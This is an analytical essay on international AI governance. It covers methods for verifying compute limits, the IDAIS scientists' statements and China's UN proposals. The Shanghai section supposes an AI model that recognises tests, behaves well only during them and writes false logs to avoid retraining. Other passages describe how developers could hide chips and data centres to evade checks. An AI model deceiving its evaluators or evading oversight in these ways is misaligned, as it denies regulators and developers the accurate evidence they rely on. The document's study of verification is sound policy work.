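The table combines ratings from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which surveys 20 mechanisms, with the assessments of Baker and Harack and their colleagues.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Usable now | Need many inspectors, who cannot watch continuously |
| Cloud providers' records | Usable now | Leave out chips that developers own, and do not add up use across providers |
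| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Usable now | Depend on someone's willingness to talk, or inability to lie |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Usable now where the operator cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Locating a chip by how long its signals take to arrive | Near-term | Special equipment might fake the location |
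| Network taps and power sensors | Months to years | Researchers have not solved how to analyse the data reliably |
| Proof of training | Research stage | A developer might design code or data that fools the repetition |
| Secure counters on chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread | Both sides must trust the chip's design and maker |

The verification methods that would help most with a treaty are the least developed. A regulator can rely on bills and visits because it can fine a company or send officials back the next week. A foreign government checking on a state that wants to deceive it needs much stronger evidence. Secure counters could take up to eight years to reach most data centres. This delay is a serious objection to the Venice design, because the signatories write that many experts expect AI to surpass human intelligence imminently.

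Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Two of the report's authors, Robert Trager and Isabella Duan, had already endorsed the idea by signing the Venice statement. But their forecast assumes conditions that would make verification harder, for example that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

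A government does not have to wait until every verification method is ready. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, while engineers add taps and sensors to existing chips. They also warn that the technical methods will probably remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. An early agreement would therefore depend heavily on whistleblowers and interviewees, who are easier to pressure in a state that controls its courts and press.

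### An illustrative case: 10,000 chips or 30,000

The difference between the methods is easier to see with numbers. The following case is illustrative. Suppose Kite's developer trains a successor, Kite 2, in a country where developers must register any training run of at least 10²⁶ operations. It declares 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their capacity. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is

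10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about a third of the threshold. An inspector later visits the data centre and finds 30,000 chips. If all of them worked on Kite 2 for the whole period, the total was

30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations,

and the developer should have registered the run.

Officials would not have found a problem through the registry. Based on the declared figures, the developer did not have to register Kite 2, so the registry would have no entry for it. If the company had submitted its figures anyway, an official could have repeated the multiplication and found it correct.

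A records audit might have raised suspicion, but not if the auditor saw only the training logs that the company chose to hand over, which would show 10,000 chips. Outside records are harder to falsify because suppliers and electricity companies keep their own copies. Ten thousand chips of this kind draw about 10 megawatts, which comes to 24,000 megawatt-hours over 100 days, while 30,000 chips would use about 72,000. An electricity bill three times as high as expected would justify a visit, though it would not prove that the company had broken the rule, since the extra chips might have been answering customers' questions. If another company had bought the extra chips and paid for their electricity, the auditor could have missed them.

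The site visit reveals the other 20,000 chips and shows that the developer's hardware declaration was false, but it doesn't prove that the training run exceeded the threshold. The true total is less than 4 per cent above it. Had the chips run at 38 per cent of capacity instead of 40, the total would have been about 9.8 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, and it would also have been under if training had stopped after 96 days. The developer could claim, too, that the extra chips never worked on Kite 2, and an inspector who arrives after training has ended can't tell by looking at them. To prove the violation, the inspector would need records from the time of the run, such as chip counters, network data or saved copies of the model.

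### The espionage objection

To examine those records, an inspector needs access to information that the company and its government want to keep secret, especially the model's weights. A government may reasonably fear that a rival will send intelligence officers as inspectors, or that a genuine inspector will reveal what he learned after he returns home.

Harack (2026) replies in *AI Verification* that computers can do much of the inspecting. With privacy-preserving methods, a company runs the checker's program on its secret data and hands over only the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data. Both sides can read the program's code beforehand and confirm that it will not store or send anything else, whereas no government can get the same guarantee about what a human inspector will remember.

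In at least one trial, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the American developer Anthropic showed, according to Harack, that organisations could inspect code together and then run it on each other's private data without revealing that data. Such experiments use confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that shields a computation even from the machine's owner. Harack believes developers and safety institutes could apply the approach at scale today.

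He does not think confidential computing would be safe for state secrets, however. It was designed for commercial customers, and he would not rely on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. It is also less suited to following a training run than to testing a finished model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, as of April 2026 it did not yet support computations spread over several AI chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

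For more sensitive work, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two states build and guard together. For Kite 2, devices in the developer's data centre would record hashes of the training data, code and weights during the run. The developer would later bring the files to the neutral centre in encrypted form. Computers there would recalculate the hashes to confirm that the files were the originals, then add up the operations and test the model against the red lines. Only the results would leave the building, so an American verifier could learn that the run used 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations without seeing the weights.

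The arrangement also protects the verifier's secrets. A test of whether Kite 2 can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who knew the questions in advance could train the model to pass.

No such centre exists yet, and the two governments would have to agree on where to put it. The larger difficulty is that the hashes are only as trustworthy as the equipment that produces them, so both sides would have to inspect all the hardware involved at the developer's data centre and monitor it continuously. Privacy-preserving methods greatly reduce what foreigners can see of Kite 2, but foreigners, or devices they trust, still have to be inside the data centre. A government mainly worried about theft might accept that, but one that objects to foreign inspection on principle would have no more reason to agree than before.

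### Hidden sites

None of these techniques works on a data centre that inspectors don't know about. If the developer had put the 20,000 extra chips in another city, inspectors would have found exactly 10,000 at the site they visited, and every hash and counter there would have matched what it had declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that as dangerous training needs fewer chips, verification is most likely to fail at finding hidden computing capacity. They measure sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and typically has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size, so satellites can usually find it. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel. With 100, the whole site fits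 into a 12-metre shipping container.

One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but these results assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state deliberately concealed its data centres, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go undetected, although the larger ones would be hard to keep secret. The missing 20,000 chips fall within that range, and a developer that could train across several locations might split them among twenty ordinary-looking buildings.

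Sales records narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the about 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for many runs the size of Kite 2.

Their main remedy is to track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, so that at least the hidden stock cannot grow. This is feasible because very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. But China makes its own AI chips, so outsiders would also need a way to count the output of Chinese factories.

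## The Shanghai and London statements, 2025–2026: from verifiable red lines to national testing

The Venice signatories expected states to need time before they could check each other's training runs. When the scientists met again, in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, they turned to the problem that a model may deceive the people who test it, which counting chips doesn't solve. In the text CHAI published from their 2023 Oxford meeting, they had warned that "future AI systems may escape human control altogether". In Shanghai, they emphasised that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts" (IDAIS, 2025).

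A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do unprompted. Kite, the imagined model from Shenzhen, may be able to write a false log entry if someone tells it to. The Shanghai signatories worry about a Kite that writes one without being told to, for example because an accurate entry would lead its developer to retrain it.

This weakens much of what the earlier statements asked for, because audits and safety cases rely heavily on test results. If Kite can recognise a test and behaves well only during the test, even an honest developer will send the regulator a misleading result. An inspector who checks whether the developer reported its tests correctly will find nothing wrong.

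### The Shanghai demands

IDAIS summarises the statement as three demands. Governments should require developers of advanced models to assure safety through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour) and monitoring before and after deployment. The international community should set "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to support them. Finally, the signatories want research on systems that are safe by design, rather than models to which developers add safety after building them.

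Monitoring after deployment follows most directly from the evidence of deception, since a model that behaved well in testing may not behave well with users. It is also the hardest part to apply to open-weight models.

Whether a red line can be verified depends on who is checking. Concordia AI, whose chief executive Brian Tse signed the statement, describes the red lines as behavioural, meaning that a tester would look for a particular action. This suits some of the Beijing red lines better than others. To test for unapproved copying, evaluators could put Kite in a sealed network next to an unguarded server and check whether a copy appears there. Deciding whether a model has "unduly" increased its power requires judgement. Even the copying test would convince only the people who ran it or trust those who did. If Chinese evaluators find no copy, the American government has only their report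 unless it can repeat or watch the test.

The demand for safety by design calls for research more than it sets a rule. One approach is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and took part in the meeting, presented his laboratory's safety research at the World AI Conference a few days later, including a project on formally verifying code that AI agents write. Such a proof covers only the code, not the model that wrote it, so it falls far short of showing that Kite itself is safe.

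The laboratory and Concordia AI also published a risk framework for developers, with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as deception and self-replication. A companion report describes tests of 18 models against them. Chinese researchers had begun testing models against red lines by the time the scientists asked governments to agree on them, but the laboratory's framework is not binding on developers.

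### A weaker body than in Venice

The Venice body would have ensured that states adopted registration, disclosure and tripwires, and would eventually have used verification to enforce national rules. The Shanghai body would have a smaller role. In IDAIS's summary, it would "coordinate on standards and verification". It could persuade evaluators in China and Britain to use the same test for unapproved copying, help them compare methods or, if both governments agreed, organise joint tests. But coordination gives it no right to see Kite's results or to penalise a state that ignores them, and the summary mentions no link to market access.

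Perhaps the signatories thought a modest body had a better chance of being useful soon. Any stronger arrangement would also need common tests, because states can hardly enforce a red line that their experts measure differently. Still, Beijing could join such a body and attend all its meetings without ever letting foreigners test a Chinese model.

The signatories included people whose employers would be affected. Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the Chinese model developer Stepfun, signed, as did Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic. Two employees of CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, also signed, which makes the reference to international verification more notable than if only academics had signed.

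After their discussions, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. IDAIS doesn't name the officials or report their reaction, though it reported enthusiasm after the 2024 Beijing meeting. According to Concordia AI, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and two American technology executives met that week with Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Hinton, who has won both the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, also met a vice minister of science and technology and told him that AI must stay under human control.

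Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) dates the meeting with Chen to 24 July, during the scientists' dialogue, but presents it as a meeting with experts attending the World AI Conference. In that account, Chen calls AI a strategic priority for the city's development and encourages the experts to work together through the conference. Concordia AI notes that the official reports of Hinton's meetings do not specify which safety risks were discussed. The reports show that the scientists had access to senior officials, but not that anyone agreed to verifiable red lines.

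Yao also argues in Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* that Shanghai, the host city, could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance. The article describes the Shanghai statement as the first global call to keep AI under human control, but the Oxford and Beijing statements, which Yao also signed, came earlier.

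### The Global Call and its deadline

Two months later, in September 2025, several of the same scientists signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that civil-society groups opened during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on international red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

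The signatories include Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the model developer Z.ai signed as organisations. A company's signature carries more weight than an employee's, such as that of OpenAI's chief scientist, who signed only as an individual.

The short text they signed calls for "clear and verifiable red lines" and robust enforcement but does not specify who would verify or enforce them. The organisers give most of the detail in their answers to common questions, which they caution may not reflect every signatory's views. They suggest that an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could check whether AI systems "from any company or country" respect the red lines, while national governments would license advanced systems and punish violations. Signing the text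 is therefore not evidence that Yao and the other Chinese signatories want nuclear-style inspectors in Chinese data centres.

The campaign also leaves the red lines themselves to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Its examples include unapproved self-replication and systems that nobody can shut down, but also social scoring and mass surveillance. UNESCO's members, China among them, have already rejected those two uses in a non-binding recommendation, though Beijing would hardly welcome outsiders checking on its surveillance. Workshops that the organisers held after the launch converged on six areas:

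- weapons of mass destruction
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

As *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, mass surveillance is not one of the six.

The deadline was never realistic. A treaty was supposed to be in operation by the end of 2026, but under the organisers' own plan, that date would bring only a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing ministers starting them. The organisers had also hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026. By the middle of that year, they reported six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty, but governments had not jointly adopted any red lines.

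They count China's premier, Li Qiang, among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which seems to overstate his position. Concordia AI's staff, who heard his 2025 speech in Shanghai, summarise it as a call for human control over AI and for wider consensus on balancing development with safety, and a leader can want both without accepting a treaty.

One route the organisers propose is for willing countries to start without the largest powers, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. But a ban on dangerous frontier models that leaves out the United States and China would miss most of the companies able to build them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* identifies another obstacle. The countries in its sample mostly regulate how people use AI, while the international debate focuses on what a model can do and on requiring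 developers to show before release that it lacks a dangerous capability. Most of those countries would need a new kind of law to require this.

### London and the threat from non-state actors

Seven months after the Global Call, the scientists met at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026 and signed a statement that contains no red lines. Tsinghua AIR posted the text on 27 May. The statement deals with people outside government, from terrorist groups to lone individuals, who could use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons.

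The signatories consider cyberattacks a more urgent problem than biological threats. They write that frontier systems can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that within a year people with minimal capacity will gain some attack capabilities that only states used to have. They think some damage is now likely. They see biological risks developing more slowly, although they report that frontier systems already outperform PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to pathogen design.

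Their main remedy is testing by national authorities. They call for leading AI jurisdictions, especially the United States and China, to develop "domestic capacity" to evaluate frontier models for hacking ability and for the help they could give someone making a biological weapon. The Chinese translation uses *zizhu*, "autonomous" or "independent", a word that Chinese officials also use for technological self-reliance. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability above which a model must be tested and its release delayed.

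Suppose Kite's hacking ability exceeds the agreed level. Chinese evaluators would test it before release, and the company would hold it back while vetted defenders, such as a hospital network's security staff, used early access to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The company could then release Kite with identity checks for users who want its most dangerous abilities. The delay would matter even more if the company planned to publish the weights.

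The signatories want these levels "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but they do not say who the parties would be. In English, a compact can be an agreement between states, but the sentence is about governments and developers, which suggests a binding arrangement between a government and the companies on its territory. The Chinese term, *falü qiyue*, is closer to "legal contract" and fits that interpretation better. Either way, a company could not choose to stop waiting just because a rival had launched.

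For biology, the signatories propose levels of oversight like those for laboratories that handle pathogens, with stricter rules as the danger grows. Authorities would get early access to risky models so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". For open-weight models, the signatories want developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, though they admit this is no lasting solution. They also want states to coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, a safeguard that works even if a criminal already has a capable model.

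Governments would exchange technical signs of AI-enabled attacks, and developers would work with the police and bodies such as Interpol. The signatories call arrangements between leading AI jurisdictions "essential" here. But they don't ask for a model register, an international body to oversee developers or states, or a way for one state to verify another's claims. They use the word "verification" only when discussing users' identities and proofs about software.

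| Statement | Registration | What developers must do | International institution | Checks between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | Models | Show that red lines will hold | A "coordination process" | None |
| Beijing 2024 | Models and training runs | Prove that five red lines will hold | An audit of national rules | Only through the audit |
| Venice 2024 | Models | Make a safety case above warning thresholds | A body that could later enforce rules | Yes, once methods exist |
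| Shanghai 2025 | Not among the three demands | Undergo evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring | A body that coordinates | Verifiable red lines |
| London 2026 | None | Test and delay models above a cyber threshold | None | None; states share threat information |

The London signatories propose strong domestic rules. A legal power to delay a company's best model is a stronger measure than an entry in a register. A state must also know that a dangerous model exists before it can test it, so requiring tests before release would serve part of the purpose of a register within each country. But the proposals no longer include any way for another country to find out whether the tests took place.

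### Retreat, or a subject that needs other tools

The London statement can look like a retreat to what governments will accept, because Beijing and Washington could each carry out nearly every measure in it with their own staff and under their own laws. Chinese officials also raise the same subject themselves. The chair's statement from Shanghai in July 2026, which Jiemian reproduces, warns of malicious use and of the threat that frontier AI poses to critical infrastructure. It came out after the London text, so it can't have been the scientists' model. Both may simply be responses to the same advances in hacking.

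The dates also make it less likely that pressure from Beijing forced a retreat. If such pressure had limited what Chinese scientists could sign, the Shanghai statement should have been the most cautious. The Safe AI Forum held the Shanghai meeting in partnership with two Chinese institutions, and two signatories worked for a ministry's research academy, yet the statement called for global red lines and international verification. Four leading Chinese scientists then signed the Global Call.

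Discussion of verification continued in China afterwards. In August 2026 a Tsinghua University centre published *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* by Dong, one of its scholars. Dong urges Chinese, American and other scientists to work out how to carry out independent checks without revealing model weights or trade secrets. Dong also warns that politics will still play a part, since someone has to decide where the red lines lie and where the test data come from.

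Scientists can work within Beijing's preferred framework and still make stronger demands. Zeng was in the writing group for the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which has a chapter on a system centred on the United Nations, and he also signed the Global Call.

The other explanation is that a narrower subject needs different tools. Three things support it, and the first is incentives. If China and the United States agreed to limit the power of their models, each would have a reason to cheat, because the cheater would get ahead. But neither country gains much when a criminal gang learns to shut down hospitals, including hospitals in that country, so each has some reason to test its models even if nobody checks.

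The signatories expect serious attacks within a year, but secure counters on AI chips are still years away. Hacking tests are also unusually hard to share, because a thorough test of Kite may uncover flaws in software that banks and armies still use. A government would be reluctant to show those flaws to a foreign inspector who might exploit them before anyone could repair them.

The London text supports this explanation. The signatories call their cyber measures "necessary but not sufficient" and describe them as illustrative steps. At the end they list loss of control, the subject of the Shanghai meeting, among the risks still ahead. Tsinghua IIIS repeats that warning in its account of the London meeting but doesn't explain why the earlier demands are missing.

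The scientists also had another forum for discussing the technical side of verification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists audit techniques, secure infrastructure for evaluations and ways to assess the risk of losing control. Three Shanghai signatories, Xu Wei, Tian Tian and Pan Xudong, contributed to the 2026 edition by Casper and Mindermann, alongside staff from Huawei and Ant Group. But a list of research priorities contains no requests to governments, and work on audit techniques can continue for years without any state agreeing to an audit.

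The subject does not explain everything, though. If a Chinese company publishes Kite's weights after a careless test, criminals can use them against hospitals in Ohio or Lagos. The company and its regulator would bear only part of the damage, so they might test less thoroughly than the rest of the world would like. Other governments would want some evidence about the test, even if they did not fear China itself. An international body is also compatible with a focus on hacking, since about 400 scientists asked for one in October 2026.

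On balance, the narrower subject is the better explanation for the missing red lines and chip counts, but a weaker one for the lack of any international check on national tests. The choice of subject may itself have been the compromise, since rival governments can fight non-state attackers without first admitting each other's inspectors. A future IDAIS statement on loss of control would be a better test. If it also asked only for domestic evaluation, the threat from criminals and terrorists could no longer explain the lack of international checks.

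## Beijing's proposals for governance through the United Nations

Chinese officials published the first of their main texts on international AI governance on 20 October 2023, the day the scientists ended their first meeting near Oxford. By July 2026 the officials had added a declaration, an action plan, a white paper and a conference statement. All five texts call for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. They also discuss safety, and most propose testing and risk levels. Parts of them therefore resemble the scientists' statements, but none gives anyone the job of checking on states.

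### The Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023

The sovereignty clause in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, concerns the supply of AI to other countries. Suppliers should "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws". If Kite, the imagined model from Shenzhen, goes on sale in Brazil, its developer has to follow Brazilian law, and nobody should use it to manipulate public opinion there. The ministry doesn't mention inspections, so the clause neither permits nor forbids them.

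The ministry also proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and wants developers to build AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced". It does not specify who should do the reviewing, which could be a Chinese regulator, a foreign regulator or the developer's own staff.

The last paragraph contains the boldest institutional proposal in any of the five texts. China supports talks within the UN "to establish an international institution to govern AI". The ministry does not say whether this institution would publish advice or inspect companies, but it asks for "consensus-based decision-making", a gradual approach and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", which suggests an advisory role. An institution that worked this way could not make China change how it supervises Kite unless China agreed.

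On 23 October China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General, and it became a General Assembly document. This circulated it to every member state without a vote.

Officials did not repeat the proposal for a governing institution in later texts. In 2024 they referred more loosely to a "governance mechanism of a global scope", and in 2025 they backed two UN bodies that only advise and discuss. The organisation China founded in Shanghai in 2026 is for cooperation.

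### The Shanghai Declaration, 2024

The Shanghai Declaration came out of the World AI Conference in July 2024. Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, describes it as a way to extend the Initiative's principles and put them into practice. Many sentences in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) begin "we agree" or "we will", but the office lists no signatories.

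The declaration expresses respect for "the right of all countries to independent development" and encourages each country to write AI laws "based on their own national conditions", though it does not use the word "sovereignty". It applies the same principle to testing, which each country should organise by risk level according to its own conditions. Under the declaration, China could put Kite in its highest risk tier while Malaysia put it in its lowest.

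The drafters support the UN as "the main channel" and agree to share testing, assessment and certification practices with international organisations and professional institutes. This could be quite useful, since a Chinese laboratory that has worked out how to test models for hacking ability could teach its method to one in Kenya. But it would share only the method and could keep Kite's results to itself. The drafters also promise to "ensure compliance and accountability in the use of AI", but name no authority, procedure or penalty.

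### Testing and traceability in the Action Plan, 2025

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, goes further than either earlier text. The ministry wants a "risk testing and evaluation system for AI" and regular safety assessments of AI in public services. It also wants countries to share information about safety threats and develop an emergency response to them, whereas neither the Initiative nor the declaration mentioned emergencies.

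The plan uses "traceability" in a narrow sense. The ministry suggests "traceability management systems for AI services" to prevent misuse. With such a system, the police might trace a fraudulent video to the account that used Kite to make it. A foreign government would not learn from the system how much computing power went into training Kite or whether the developer had hidden a bad test result.

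The ministry's most promising idea is in its point about helping developing countries, where it encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Kenya, which has few evaluators of its own, could then save money by accepting a Chinese assessment of Kite without repeating the tests.

The Venice signatories also wanted states to recognise each other's safety frameworks. They combined this with research into ways for states to check each other's claims, because an assessment's reliability depends on who carried it out. The ministry's plan leaves out this research. It would still allow Kenya to ask to watch the Chinese evaluators at work before recognising their results, but a government that mainly wants access to a cheap and capable model has little reason to do so.

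The ministry looks to ITU, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission for technical standards. Precise standards could provide the common tests required for the scientists' red lines. The ministry separately proposes a "unified computing power standard system", which it lists under infrastructure with clean power and data centres. A common unit of computing power would also help governments that later wanted a shared threshold for registering training runs.

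Respect for national sovereignty is one of the plan's guiding principles. The ministry repeats this principle in the point on the UN, calling for global digital governance that respects "national sovereignty and developmental differences".

### Sovereign equality in the 2026 white paper

*More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, explains the principle at greater length. The paper covers subjects from climate change to outer space and gives AI only a few paragraphs. It calls sovereign equality "the supreme norm regulating state-to-state relations" and says countries of any size are "equally entitled to participate in, deliberate on, and benefit from global governance".

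Sovereignty in this sense is about a state's rank and is compatible with inspection. A treaty that opened every country's data centres to the same inspectors would treat all countries equally, even though most visits would be to the few that train frontier models.

The office is much vaguer than the scientists about what AI must not do. It wants governments to guard "the red line of security and ethics" but doesn't list any forbidden behaviour, whereas the scientists' Beijing statement lists five kinds. The white paper doesn't propose testing models, registering them or reporting incidents. It is most specific about the military dangers of AI, and calls for weapons to "remain under human control at all times".

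A month later China introduced a related principle at a UN meeting on the security of information technology. It had long promoted cyber sovereignty, the idea that each state decides how the internet works within its borders. China now also asks other states to respect "digital sovereignty", according to *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If that covers data and computing, Beijing could use it to refuse foreign monitoring devices in Chinese data centres. But officials do not make this argument in any of the five main texts. Their reluctance to accept foreign inspectors is inferred from what they leave out.

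### A close reading of the 2026 Chair's Statement

The July 2026 Chair's Statement of the World AI Conference is the only one of the five texts that mentions frontier models by name. In the version Jiemian reproduces, the Chinese hosts also say more about emergencies and AI agents than officials did in the earlier texts. They use the word "sovereignty" only in the closing passage on the new Shanghai organisation. The table lists their main safety proposals and what each would need before outsiders could use it to check on a developer or a state.

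| What the hosts want | Who would act | What a check would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Technical monitoring and risk warnings | Not specified, presumably national authorities | A duty to pass warnings on, and a way to confirm them |
| "Tiered and category-based management" of AI | Not specified, presumably national regulators | Common tiers, and someone to review each country's decisions |
| "Necessary guardrails" on large language models and safe deployment of frontier models | Leading AI companies | Tests by someone other than the company |
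| Limits on what AI agents may decide, and records of what they do | Not specified, presumably developers and operators | Access to the records |
| Crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale" | States together | A duty to report incidents, and a right to investigate them |
| Mutual recognition of standards | States | Evidence that a model meets the standard |

In the passage on frontier models, the hosts ask "global leading AI enterprises" to "advance R&D with prudence", but they don't suggest that anyone judge whether a company has been prudent enough. Kite's developer could therefore choose its own guardrails, unless Chinese law requires more, whereas under the scientists' statements it would have to convince a regulator or an independent expert.

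Of these proposals, the emergency mechanism is the closest to the scientists' ideas. It resembles the Venice statement's contingency plan, though the hosts mainly have terrorists and organised crime in mind. Suppose a gang uses Kite to cut off the electricity in part of Thailand. With a global mechanism, Thai officials would know whom to call in Beijing, and Chinese experts might help restore the supply. But without a register, the officials might not know which model the gang had used. They would also have no right to see Kite's test results, so they could not find out whether the developer had known about the danger.

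The foreign ministry's Action Plan calls for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments. A year later, the hosts ask for less, mentioning only mutual recognition of standards. Thailand could accept that a Chinese standard is strict enough and still have no evidence that Kite meets it. The stated aim, to "lower the costs and thresholds of international AI cooperation", concerns trade as much as safety. The change in wording may not be deliberate, since the two documents have different purposes and ranks.

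The hosts do not propose a registry, an audit or any verification of states. A chair's statement needs no signatures, so other governments' refusal to sign can't explain the omission. The hosts may have wanted to avoid embarrassing their guests, but a host that considered international checks important could at least have suggested studying them.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In the Action Plan and the Chair's Statement, Beijing supports two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) defines their work. The Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its record. Both bodies may only address non-military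 AI, so neither can take up the white paper's demand for human control of weapons.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country, including China and the United States. Their main task is to write an annual report on existing research, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Members can tell governments that current tests miss certain dangers, but are not supposed to say which tests governments should require. They have no mandate to test Kite or to demand records from its developer.

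The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups. They discuss cooperation and share best practices on seven subjects, including safe AI, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source models. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary. At the second Dialogue, in 2027, the co-chairs will also try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance.

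Neither body is permanent. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. The UN has to provide their staff support from its existing resources and voluntary contributions.

The Panel and the Dialogue could still make oversight easier to establish. If the Panel concluded that a test reliably detects self-copying, governments could agree on it more readily. But they would need a new decision, and probably a treaty, before anyone could apply the test to Kite against China's wishes.

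### The Geneva session, July 2026

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The European Union's statement there, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), described it as the first time all UN members had gathered for a meeting on AI governance. All 193 were entitled to attend, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries among more than 3,000 participants.

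Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of IDAIS, co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Panel presented its first report in Geneva, and IISD summarises it as a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) list some of the findings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The size of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles about every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind, and it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of a danger is clear.

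The report nevertheless contains no policy recommendations, which the co-chairs argued would politicise the Panel's role as a source of evidence. Bengio had signed much more specific demands at the IDAIS meetings, where he spoke only for himself. Omitting recommendations may help the Panel keep the trust of more governments, but it leaves others to propose the rules.

China's most prominent contributions concerned development. Ambassador Jia Guide spoke on "Bridging AI Divides", according to *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China also belonged to a bloc of developing countries, the Group of 77 and China, for which Uruguay delivered a joint statement (Group of 77, 2026).

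CAICT, the ministry research academy where two of the Shanghai signatories work, made the Chinese proposal closest to the scientists' demands at a separate UN technology summit in Geneva that week. It invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate large AI models. Tanner and colleagues, who report the initiative, mention no obligation to submit a model. The initiative could help evaluators agree on how to test Kite if its developer allows testing.

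Washington showed limited interest in the Dialogue. It took part at working level, and a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The results were modest. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technology, lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI's promise for development, if governments weigh it against the risks
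- the need to close gaps in infrastructure, skills and computing power
- human rights, especially the protection of children
- international cooperation, with the UN as a "convening platform"

Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the four themes on the agenda but is not one of the four areas of convergence. Governments' priorities may explain this. Tanner and colleagues report that, in consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A forum in which every government has an equal say will probably spend more time on access to computing power than on inspections of frontier models, even if China never objects to inspections.

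### The argument for an equal voice

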